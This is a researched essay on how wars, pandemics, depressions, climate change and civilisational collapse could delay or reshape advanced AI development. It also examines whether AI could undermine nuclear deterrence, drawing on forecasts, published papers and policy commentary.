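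Covid-19 killed about 0.3 percent of humanity and disrupted chip supply chains for years, but it had no obvious effect on the pace of AI. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in the pandemic's first months and ChatGPT in November 2022. The chip shortage and hopes for 5G mobile networks led TSMC to invest much more in 2021. Its investment then stayed roughly flat, falling slightly in 2023 and 2024, and Stratechery blames this caution for the later shortage of AI chips. TSMC's misjudgement of demand may therefore have slowed AI more than the pandemic did.

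Covid-19 is a poor guide to a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, which would be about thirty times as deadly. Researchers can work from home, but the people who run power stations and chip factories mostly cannot. If large numbers of them died or stayed away, production could stop even with every building and machine intact, though it could restart once others had learned their jobs.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised European gas prices to more than four times their level before the Iran war, but Epoch AI knows of no broad shutdown of Europe's most profitable factories. The large technology companies began their enormous investment in AI data centres during the war in Ukraine.

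The Iran war of 2026 affected the AI supply chain more directly. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Gas prices rose by about 70 percent in Europe and Asia. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iranian drones or missiles also forced three data centres offline.

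Analysts disagreed about what would happen to chipmaking. In March, Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, warned that shortages would begin within weeks. In June, Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, wrote that East Asian chip factories had used up almost all their emergency stocks. But Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, expected a "nothing burger" for chip sales because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly to shocks. Oxford Economics (2026), in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, predicted that the AI investment boom would continue.

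The optimists were right, at least about advanced chips. TSMC's profit from July to September 2026 was almost 69 percent higher than a year earlier, and its revenue was 50 percent higher, according to RYT9 (2026). Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also describes growing shipments of the company's newest chips. Kara had predicted that chipmakers would ration helium in favour of AI chips, which earn the highest margins. Such rationing may be why the shortage did AI so little harm.

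The Gulf's own plans also survived. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes were meant to make investors hesitate but failed to do so. In any case, Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres.

These shocks are weak evidence of what would happen if a war destroyed the main chip factories. A chipmaker can get scarce helium by outbidding a hospital, but paying more would not get anyone chips from a factory that has stopped working.

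### The odds of derailment before 2043

Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at a drug company, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their paper for a contest. They broke the arrival of AGI by 2043 into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Three of the steps are avoiding derailment by war, by pandemic and by economic depression.

For war, they put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 percent, and the chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline at 75 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 30 percent chance of derailment. Before accounting for AI's effect on war, they would have put the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at about 30 percent and of a global war at about 10 percent, with some overlap. They raised the total to 40 percent because they think progress in AI makes war more likely. A country that expects a rival's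 AI to wipe out its exports and its military standing has a reason to attack before that happens.

They allowed a 5 percent chance that a natural pandemic would derail AI and a 5 percent chance that an engineered one would, which left about a 90 percent chance (0.95 × 0.95) that neither would. They put the chance of a disease as deadly as the 1918 influenza at about 18 percent over twenty years, but thought that most such outbreaks would not derail AI, because vaccines might contain the disease, the delay might be short, or the outbreak might come after AI had arrived.

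They estimate a 95 percent chance that no depression will derail AI. They count one depression in about two hundred years of American history that clearly slowed invention. Patent applications fell by more than 40 percent in the 1930s and did not return to their old peak until the 1960s. That rate implies about a 10 percent chance of another such depression in twenty years, and they assume that half of depressions would derail AI.

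The product is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60 percent. The true figure on these assumptions may be a little higher, because these disasters tend to occur together. A world war would probably cause a depression, so the scenarios in which war delays AI past the deadline overlap with those in which a depression does.

Without these three disaster steps, the paper's estimated chance of AGI by 2043 would rise only from 0.4 percent to 0.7 percent. The estimate is low mainly because of technical steps, such as a 16 percent chance that AI becomes cheap enough to do human work for under $25 an hour. Someone who thinks the paper is far too pessimistic about technology could still accept its estimates of war.

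But the estimates also depend on when AI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if it came by 2043, it would most probably come near the end of that period. A disaster that happens before AI arrives derails it only if the delay pushes its arrival past 2042. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2041, a two-year delay is enough, but if it would arrive in 2030, the delay must be at least thirteen years.

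An early date also leaves less time for a war to start. A 40 percent chance of a severe war over twenty years is about 2.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over the four years to the end of 2030. If one severe war in five would delay AI by thirteen years or more, and that share is probably too high, the chance that war derails AI past 2042 is 2 percent, compared with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30 percent. They themselves tell readers who expect AI within five or ten years to consider cutting the derailment figures substantially.

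AI has progressed much faster since 2023 than they expected, so many readers should now make that cut. The cut is clearly right for anyone who expects advanced AI by 2030, as Patel does. Someone who accepts Erdil's median date of 2040 should change the figures less, since a three-year delay would still push AI past the 2043 deadline. For anyone who expects AI around 2050, as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, the deadline is irrelevant and only the length of the delay matters.

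Progress also affects how much a loss of chip factories would delay AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion of Taiwan to delay AI by years if it happens before enough hardware exists. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and advanced AI needs four times today's stock. If a war stopped production today, developers would have a quarter of the chips they need, but if it happened in two years, they would already have enough. Nobody knows how much hardware advanced AI needs, but each year of chip production makes a delay less likely.

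### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most important single place for AI development. It makes more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* (Thornhill, 2026). TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, but chips made there have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery.

Forecasts of a war over Taiwan vary widely. In late 2025, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), gave a 10 percent chance of invasion by 2028. A related question gave a 40 percent chance of a full blockade by 2030 and 70 percent by 2035. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that prices on the prediction market Manifold implied a 22 percent chance of invasion by the end of 2027, which it considers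 a bit high, and 37 percent before 2030. On another Metaculus question, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 41 percent if China does not disavow force and 10 percent if it does.

American officials told Reuters that they consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). Purges have set back China's military preparations, and Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials think the danger could grow if Taiwan's governing party wins a fourth term. Hobepappel's *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment* (2026) also expects China's leader, Xi Jinping, to hold back in the coming years if Taiwan does not declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines. If both assessments are right, a Taiwan war would probably come too late to disrupt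 AI that arrives by 2028, but the risk of disruption would be higher for AI that arrives in the 2030s.

An invasion of Taiwan would probably stop its chip factories even if no bomb hit them. TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu said that "nobody can control TSMC by force," because its factories need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that staff might refuse to work, suppliers might disable software remotely, and either side might sabotage the machines. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, since the threat would not deter China and the loss would cripple Taiwan's economy. They find quiet damage to a few key machines more credible.

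A blockade of Taiwan could do much of the same harm. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast that a blockade would cut world output by 5 percent, about as much as the financial crisis of 2008–09 or Covid-19. Chips are harder to stockpile than oil, and companies that switch suppliers may have to redesign software and repeat certification.

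*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of how long the damage would last, which measure different things. One report estimates that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, which means making chips as good as TSMC's, even if only a few. A discussion predicts that world production of microprocessors would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. That prediction assumes that the world would have to replace Taiwan's engineers and specialised suppliers as well as its factories.

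For AI, something between the two is more likely. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas plants would have little spare capacity at first. Chip designers need years to get a design working in another company's factory, and new factories take two to three years to build before engineers can begin to reduce the share of faulty chips. But AI companies could outbid phone and car makers for whatever capacity remained. A severe shortage lasting three to five years seems a reasonable guess if the fighting stays around Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* describes one analyst's view that the war would cripple South Korean chipmakers too, and in that case the shortage would last longer.

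The expected delay is the chance of a war before AI arrives multiplied by the delay the war would cause. If the chance is 25 percent, a 20-month delay gives an expected delay of five months, a four-year delay gives one year, and a 15-year delay gives almost four years. Anyone forecasting AI for the 2030s should allow for this, but according to the article, few forecasters do. Even the longest of these delays would only move AI from 2030 to 2045, and most people alive today would live to face it.

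### Whether war could speed AI up

War may also bring more money and urgency to AI development. Governments at war fund research they would not pay for in peacetime, and the United States built an atomic bomb in about three years during the Second World War. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes AI as critical to the American campaign against Iran, and notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's servers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if American or Chinese leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive during a war, they might start secret projects like the one that built the bomb.

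The same article also predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, and says the two countries might sabotage each other enough to delay AI significantly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that armies could also divert chips from AI research to other military work. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* adds that a war could end trade between China and the United States, and that attacks on power grids could delay both countries' AI even without a nuclear exchange.

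The effect on AI development probably depends most on whether the chip factories survive. A government can double its AI budget in a month, but if the factories are destroyed, nobody will be able to make the chips it needs for three years. A war elsewhere, or a long period of hostility without fighting, is therefore more likely to speed up AI than a war over Taiwan would be. The Iran war did not interrupt the boom in AI chips, and it clearly showed armies what AI can do for them.

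Rapid AI progress could also provoke an attack on Taiwan. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy the chipmaker TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. Such an attack would delay further AI progress, and the length of the delay would depend on how many chips the United States already had.

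### Heat, water, electricity and economic loss from climate change

Climate change would affect AI development mainly by causing many local problems. Hot weather makes it harder to cool data centres, whose chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. During the British heatwave of July 2022, cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London, and some services went down for about a day. Companies can pay for stronger cooling or build in cooler places.

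Water is more of a problem for chip factories, which use large amounts of very pure water to rinse wafers and are hard to move. In the severe drought of 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for homes and industry, and farmers lost their crops. TSMC brought in water by truck, and its factories kept running. A longer drought could force cuts in production, but a government that depends on chip exports would probably cut water to almost all other users first.

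Hot, dry weather could cause blackouts, because heat raises demand for air conditioning while drought reduces hydroelectric power and can leave some power stations short of cooling water. Blackouts harm chip factories more than high electricity prices do, because an interruption can ruin wafers partway through production. After a winter storm cut off power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, production took more than a month to return to normal. Epoch AI suspects that in a severe energy shortage, Taiwan and South Korea would ration power to other businesses before chip factories.

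Climate change will also make the world poorer than it would otherwise be, which leaves less money for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that by 2100 warming has cut world output by 10 percent. Spread evenly over the years from now, that is about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year. By comparison, the chipmaker TSMC raised its investment by 37 percent in 2025 and planned to raise it by about another third in 2026. If advanced AI is ten years away, this loss would hardly change when it arrives. If it is fifty years away, world output would be about 7 percent lower by then, and research budgets might be smaller by a similar proportion.

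## Whether AI built during or after a disaster would be safer

A disaster that most people survive would probably delay advanced AI without preventing it. Its effect on AI risk would depend on how carefully the survivors built AI. They might have more years to learn how to make it safe, but they might also be poorer, more hostile to one another and in more of a hurry.

Nick Beckstead considers whether a catastrophe would increase or reduce later dangers in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He thinks an increase is more likely, but says it would be hard to justify this judgement formally.

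### More time, less money and more caution

The best argument that a delay would help is that a catastrophe might damage industry more than science and social institutions, so society would be more mature by the time it could build advanced AI. Soeren Mindermann, commenting on Beckstead's post, adds that people who expect today's institutions to be unready for AI might see such a disaster as the only path to a good outcome, since it could delay AI by a few hundred years. Beckstead replies that a catastrophe could damage whatever has driven both technical and social progress, so he does not expect it to slow technology more than social progress.

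He also thinks it is very hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, because nobody knows what work will be needed. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2015, because safety researchers can experiment on capable AI models and have a long list of unsolved problems. But their experiments need chips and electricity, which a disaster would make scarce.

Suppose a disaster delays AI by *D* years, slows safety research to a fraction *r* of its normal pace during the delay, and destroys *L* years' worth of earlier safety work. The net gain is *rD* − *L* years of research. A four-year delay at half pace with nothing lost adds two years of research. If the disaster also destroys three years' worth of work, AI arrives with one year less safety research behind it than it would have had without the disaster. After a collapse, *r* could be close to zero for generations, so even a delay of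 centuries might add almost nothing.

A poorer world could also afford fewer large AI projects, and a few projects are easier to supervise than many. However, much of the money for safety research comes from AI companies and people who got rich from technology, so safety funding would shrink too. After a war, governments would probably protect the AI projects that could give them a military advantage and cut other research first. A shortage of money is therefore more likely to make AI safer after a natural pandemic or a depression than after a war.

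AI built after a disaster might be safer if survivors were more cautious, but Beckstead doubts that caution about one danger spreads to others. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when they argue for better defences against disease, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Mindermann answers that a disaster caused by a failure of international coordination, unlike the pandemic, might teach governments to cooperate. Beckstead replies that coordination failures have helped cause many devastating wars, which probably did little to help countries cooperate on climate change.

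The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that governments founded the United Nations to prevent another world war, but also that the Second World War would not have happened without the First. It considers the tendency of wars to cause more wars stronger than any tendency to prevent them. Disasters likewise seem more likely to make AI less safe than to make it safer. An exception would be a disaster that people knew AI had helped cause, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen, because their caution would then apply to AI directly.

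### Lost people, distrust and secrecy

A disaster could kill people whose skills are hard to replace, as the First World War killed Henry Moseley, one of the leading experimental physicists of the time. Beckstead argues that science depends on supportive institutions and on tacit knowledge, which researchers pass on by working with students. If a catastrophe hit the few places strongest in science, progress could stall for decades. AI safety research is especially vulnerable to such losses because far fewer people work on it than on AI in general, and many of them live in the same few cities.

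Distrust between states may be more damaging than the loss of researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that war speeds up technology, makes governments accept more risk to get it first, and makes cooperation harder. Its main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The American bomb project in the Second World War employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India began its programme after a conflict with China, and Pakistan began its own after its 1971 war with India.

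The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons are mainly useful in war, while AI earns money in peacetime. Companies are already developing AI about as fast as they can, so a war might not speed it up much, but it could still change who controls the work and how much outsiders know about it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that a war could lead to secret AI projects and predicts that there would be little room for safety research or coordination.

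Secret projects can do some safety work. Before testing a nuclear bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But outside scientists could not check the calculation. A secret AI project would have the same weakness, and rivals would not know whether it was taking precautions. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, even after it signed a treaty banning them. This precedent would give a government good reason to doubt a rival's promise to slow down AI.

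### The values of those who build AI

If alignment research goes well, advanced AI will probably do what its makers want, so their values will still matter. Beckstead thinks present conditions are unusually good by historical standards. He fears that after a catastrophe, less capable and less thoughtful scientists might build superintelligence for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. Haydn Belfield, commenting on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, likewise thinks the ethics and politics of a recovered world are a more important question than whether humanity would recover.

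One reason for optimism is a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses. They argue that societies that include many people in government innovate more than societies in which a small group exploits everyone else. If so, humane societies should tend to lead in technology in the long run. But under this theory, exploitative regimes can still grow quickly while they are far behind the technological frontier. Survivors of a collapse would be in that position, because they would mostly be copying technology invented before the collapse. A dictatorship could copy technology well enough to reach advanced AI.

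Catastrophes do not always make societies harsher. After the Black Death, a shortage of workers in Western Europe raised wages and helped end serfdom. But the plague killed people without destroying land, so each surviving peasant had more of it. A nuclear war would destroy wealth as well as people, and the survivors might well be poorer.

### The rush when chips return

Even a delay without a collapse could end badly if chips became plentiful again quickly. During a shortage, researchers would keep looking for ways to get more from each chip. If, for example, their methods became twice as efficient every year, the same number of chips could do sixteen times as much work after four years. When chips became plentiful again, AI could become much more capable in a single step, and safety researchers would have less chance to find faults in systems of intermediate ability.

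The jump would probably be smaller than this, because a chip shortage would make it harder for researchers to test new methods, and new factories increase production gradually. Still, governments and companies that had been behind for years would want to catch up, and each would know its rivals had the same chance. The danger would be greatest after a war that left two hostile states able to build AI at about the same time.

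A war between major powers would probably make later AI more dangerous, whereas a natural pandemic that slowed chip production for a year or two could have little effect or even make it slightly safer. A disaster that brought down industrial civilisation is harder to judge, because the survivors would have to rebuild it before they could develop AI.

### Whether a collapse would lead to extinction

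In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether each of three disasters would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thinks extinction is "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies and buildings and climate are unaffected. It is "very unlikely" if 90 percent die in something like a nuclear war followed by nuclear winter, and "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99 percent die, which would leave 800,000 people. Her estimate passes 50 percent only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

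If a disaster killed half of all people, the survivors could live on stored food and other supplies for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm. Many already know how, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez also considers evidence against this optimism, such as the Franklin expedition, a well-equipped party of more than 100 men who died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

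Her strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and a few hundred people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. If each of *n* groups independently has a chance *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them do is *pⁿ*. The table applies this formula to 8 million survivors, assuming each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
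|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45 percent |
| 1 million | 8 | 92 percent |

Rodriguez does not believe that a group of 100,000 people would face such bad odds. The weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent, which understates the chance of extinction if the same winter or disease affects every group. Her estimates also leave out the possibility of a second catastrophe and of centuries of stagnation. She explains in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that she took up the subject because she did not know whether collapse would be as bad as extinction.

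### Whether the survivors would rebuild industry

The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about recovery in his book *What We Owe the Future*. If 99 percent of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, but they would have tools, buildings and books that nobody had then. At least 230,000 libraries are in countries without a defence alliance with a nuclear power, according to the book's *End Notes*. MacAskill roughly estimates a 95 percent chance of recovery if easily mined coal remains and 90 percent if it does not.

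In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also expects recovery from most disasters, as happened after the Black Death. His estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is about a fortieth of the superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. Together, the two estimates imply that about one such war in forty would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Beckstead is less confident of recovery because no event of that size has happened in an industrial world.

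Jehn (2024) estimates that recovery from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That includes about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial society and 500 more to industrialise. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 to 25 percent in fifty years, but it could borrow from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors with good libraries might industrialise in less than Jehn's 500 years, though more slowly than China did.

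The main objection is that earlier generations have used up the easiest coal, oil and metal ores. Jehn therefore thinks recovery to a pre-industrial level is likely, but recovery beyond that is quite uncertain. However, a lot of coal remains near the surface. According to What We Owe The Future, the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States holds more than half as much energy as the world used from 1800 to 1850. Surface coal reserves in 2010 held slightly more energy than all the fossil fuel people burned between 1800 and 1980. Survivors could also take metal from ruined cities. The objection becomes stronger if people keep burning coal for another century, or if civilisation collapses more than once and each recovery uses up more of what is left.

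A first collapse would also be a reason to expect another. In an example from What We Owe The Future, someone is 90 percent confident in a theory that puts the chance of collapse at 1 percent a century, and 10 percent confident in one that puts it at 40 percent. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.9 percent. After a collapse, Bayes' theorem raises their confidence in the more pessimistic theory to 0.04/0.049, or about 82 percent. The chance of a second collapse, once civilisation has recovered, is then about 33 percent a century. Before they reached the danger from AI, the survivors' descendants would have to get through the dangers of the nuclear age again, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out about technological resets in general.

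Very little of today's AI safety work is likely to help people building AI after a disaster. Most of it exists only as computer files, and ordinary drives rarely keep data for more than a few decades without maintenance. Libraries might preserve general textbooks on mathematics and computing, but the experiments on today's models would probably be lost.

### When preventing disasters is AI safety work

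If a disaster would make later AI more dangerous, preventing it lowers AI risk by the chance of the disaster multiplied by the increase in risk it would cause. Suppose a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would raise AI risk from 10 to 15 percent. The forecasts imply at most about a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe before 2040. At 2 percent, preventing it for certain would lower AI risk by 0.1 percentage points. Safety research that cut the risk from 10 to 9 percent would lower it ten times as much.

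A war between major powers could matter more, even if it killed far fewer people, because it is more likely. If such a war had a 20 percent chance of occurring before advanced AI and raised the risk by the same five points, preventing it would lower AI risk by one percentage point. So the disasters that matter most to AI safety may be those that cause the most hostility between AI powers, which are not always the deadliest. The Center on Long-Term Risk goes further and prefers direct work on international cooperation to work on catastrophic risks in general.

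A disaster that merely delays AI is beneficial overall only if the extra time prevents more harm than the disaster causes. If the delay cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 10 to 9 percent, it would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation, but losing a tenth of humanity in the disaster would mean 800 million deaths. Someone who cares most about future generations might accept those deaths for a lower risk of extinction. But if one such disaster in forty led to extinction or permanent collapse, the disaster would add 2.5 percentage points of existential risk, while the delay would remove only one. An agreement to slow AI down could provide the same research time without the deaths.

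Preparing for recovery is different from preventing disasters. Shelters and food stocks would help people survive a war, but they would not stop the war from leaving governments hostile and secretive. Keeping durable copies of safety research in several countries would be a cheap way to make sure survivors did not have to start that research again.

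## How AI changes the other dangers

The calculations so far treated AI and the other dangers as independent, with a background hazard that stayed the same whatever happened in AI. But AI progress can make a nuclear war or a pandemic more or less likely, and the effect may differ before and after advanced AI arrives. Suppose the hazard is *h₁* a year until advanced AI arrives in year *T*, and *h₂* a year after that. The chance of a catastrophe within *t* years is then

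P = 1 − e^(−h₁T − h₂(t − T)).

The pre-emption argument depends on *h₁* but not *h₂*, because a catastrophe comes first only if it happens before year *T*. The acceleration argument works only if *h₂* is well below *h₁*. If the approach of advanced AI raises *h₁*, another catastrophe is more likely to come first, but part of that danger then comes from AI.

### How rapid AI progress could undo deterrence

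Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a state's ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with devastating force. While both sides have it, starting a nuclear war is suicidal. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies existential risk, describes how AI could upset this balance. He uses "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI automates scientific research, so that weapons change much faster than they do now. New weapons might leave no peaceful arrangement that suits every nuclear power, or confused or frightened leaders might fail to find one that exists.

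Cotton-Barratt starts from the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states fight. War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. States may still fight when one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the bargain, which is called a commitment problem.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 40 from a war. One of them will soon have AI-designed weapons that raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. It will then expect 80 from a war, so it will concede no more than 20. The other state therefore does better by fighting now, for an expected 40. The state getting the weapons could promise the other 45, which would leave both better off than a war today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once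 it had the weapons.

Nuclear retaliation changes this calculation. If fighting does 100 units of damage to each side, the weaker state expects a net loss of 50 from attacking, which is worse than conceding everything. A state that is merely falling behind therefore has little reason to start a nuclear war. It has more reason to sabotage or threaten its rival's data centres or chip supply, and the main danger is that these actions escalate.

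The motive to strike first is stronger if a new technology would let one side destroy the other's second-strike forces. Once the technology works, its owner can attack without fear of retaliation, so the rival may act before then. Cotton-Barratt adds that if weapons come to favour attackers, even a state that is clearly ahead might attack to stop a rival from inventing something destructive.

Private information makes both problems worse. A state with a secret weapon may not want to demonstrate it, because its rivals would learn how to counter it. Each side could then believe it is stronger, or fear a breakthrough the other has not made. When progress is rapid, states have more to hide and leaders have less time to understand what they learn. Dictators may also come to think AI will let them rule without anyone's support, which would remove one reason to avoid an unpopular war.

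Before considering any of these mechanisms, Cotton-Barratt thinks AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. This uncertainty raises the expected risk. If the risk is now 0.1 percent a year, the average of 0.01 percent and 1 percent is about 0.5 percent, five times the current level. After considering the mechanisms, he expects AI to increase the risk. He is unsure whether nuclear war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the largest risk from AI.

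### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Much of this danger depends on whether AI could defeat a second strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it probably could not. An attacker would have to destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable its command network, or intercept whatever it launched in reply.

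Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface wakes. But a defender can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

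An attacker has to destroy every submarine and launcher, which is much harder than tracking a typical one. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the chances are independent, it destroys all of them only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent each, the figure is 90 percent. But the chances might not be independent. A new way to see through seawater could expose a whole fleet at once, or a flaw in the tracking software could keep a whole fleet hidden.

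AI makes mobile missile launchers easier to find because it can search satellite images far faster than people can. Lalwani argues that defenders can respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys or moving launchers under cloud cover. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed. An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that warheads are simple devices with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable.

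*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to missile defence has always been cost, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. If interceptors then cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could afford a defence.

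A tenfold saving is a lot to expect. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold, so a tenfold saving would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks parts could get much cheaper, citing star trackers, which help satellites orient themselves and can sell for over $100,000, though their components may cost only a few thousand.

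Decoys could also cancel the defender's advantage. Suppose each $1 million missile carries ten decoys costing $10,000 each, and the defender cannot distinguish them from the warhead. The attacker pays $1.1 million, and the defender needs eleven interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million in total. Pimpale's argument is strongest if AI can also identify decoys reliably. Winter-Levy doubts that it can, because rivals would try to corrupt its training data.

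The speed of AI-driven research is a better reason to worry. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipyards began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated research, a rival might find a way to defeat such a submarine before its owner could modify it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would protect states without comparable AI only temporarily. Lalwani also accepts that a sudden leap in AI could change her conclusion. But an attacker would also have to build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, which takes years even with excellent designs.

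A successful disarming strike is therefore unlikely before advanced AI arrives, especially if it arrives by 2030. It becomes more plausible afterwards if one state gets far ahead. But states might act on their fears much earlier. Pimpale expects a state that fears for its deterrent to build more weapons, shorten the time it allows for decisions and prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Goldstein and Salib worry about "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically if the leadership were destroyed. These measures protect a state's ability to retaliate but make accidental war more likely.

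Goldstein and Salib also consider a world in which nuclear deterrence still works after the arrival of advanced AI. The leading state could not safely invade another nuclear power, but it could expect to win proxy wars elsewhere and might start more of them. War could then become more common even if the risk of a full nuclear exchange barely rose.

### Better warning and diplomacy

AI may also make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders better information. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and that AI could help process and verify reports of missile launches. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists more accurate early warning among the arguments for automation.

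Better warning systems do not guarantee safer decisions. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), fears that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to question a false alarm. Developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones.

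The risk of a mistaken war is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If AI halved the number of false alarms but made leaders three times as likely to trust and act on each one, the risk would rise by half. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most common when a technology is new. People may later trust it less than its performance deserves before, ideally, their confidence comes to match its accuracy. He also expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the danger from false alarms is worst where deterrence already looks weak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before adequate safety frameworks exist.

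AI could help leaders understand a crisis before it happens. For *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay used a language model to run hundreds of simulations of wars between the United States and its rivals. Sides most often used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was at stake, and the exchanges usually stayed limited. Exercises with human players gave similar results, but this is weak confirmation because Keay had given the model material from earlier war games. The simulations are more useful for exposing assumptions than for estimating probabilities.

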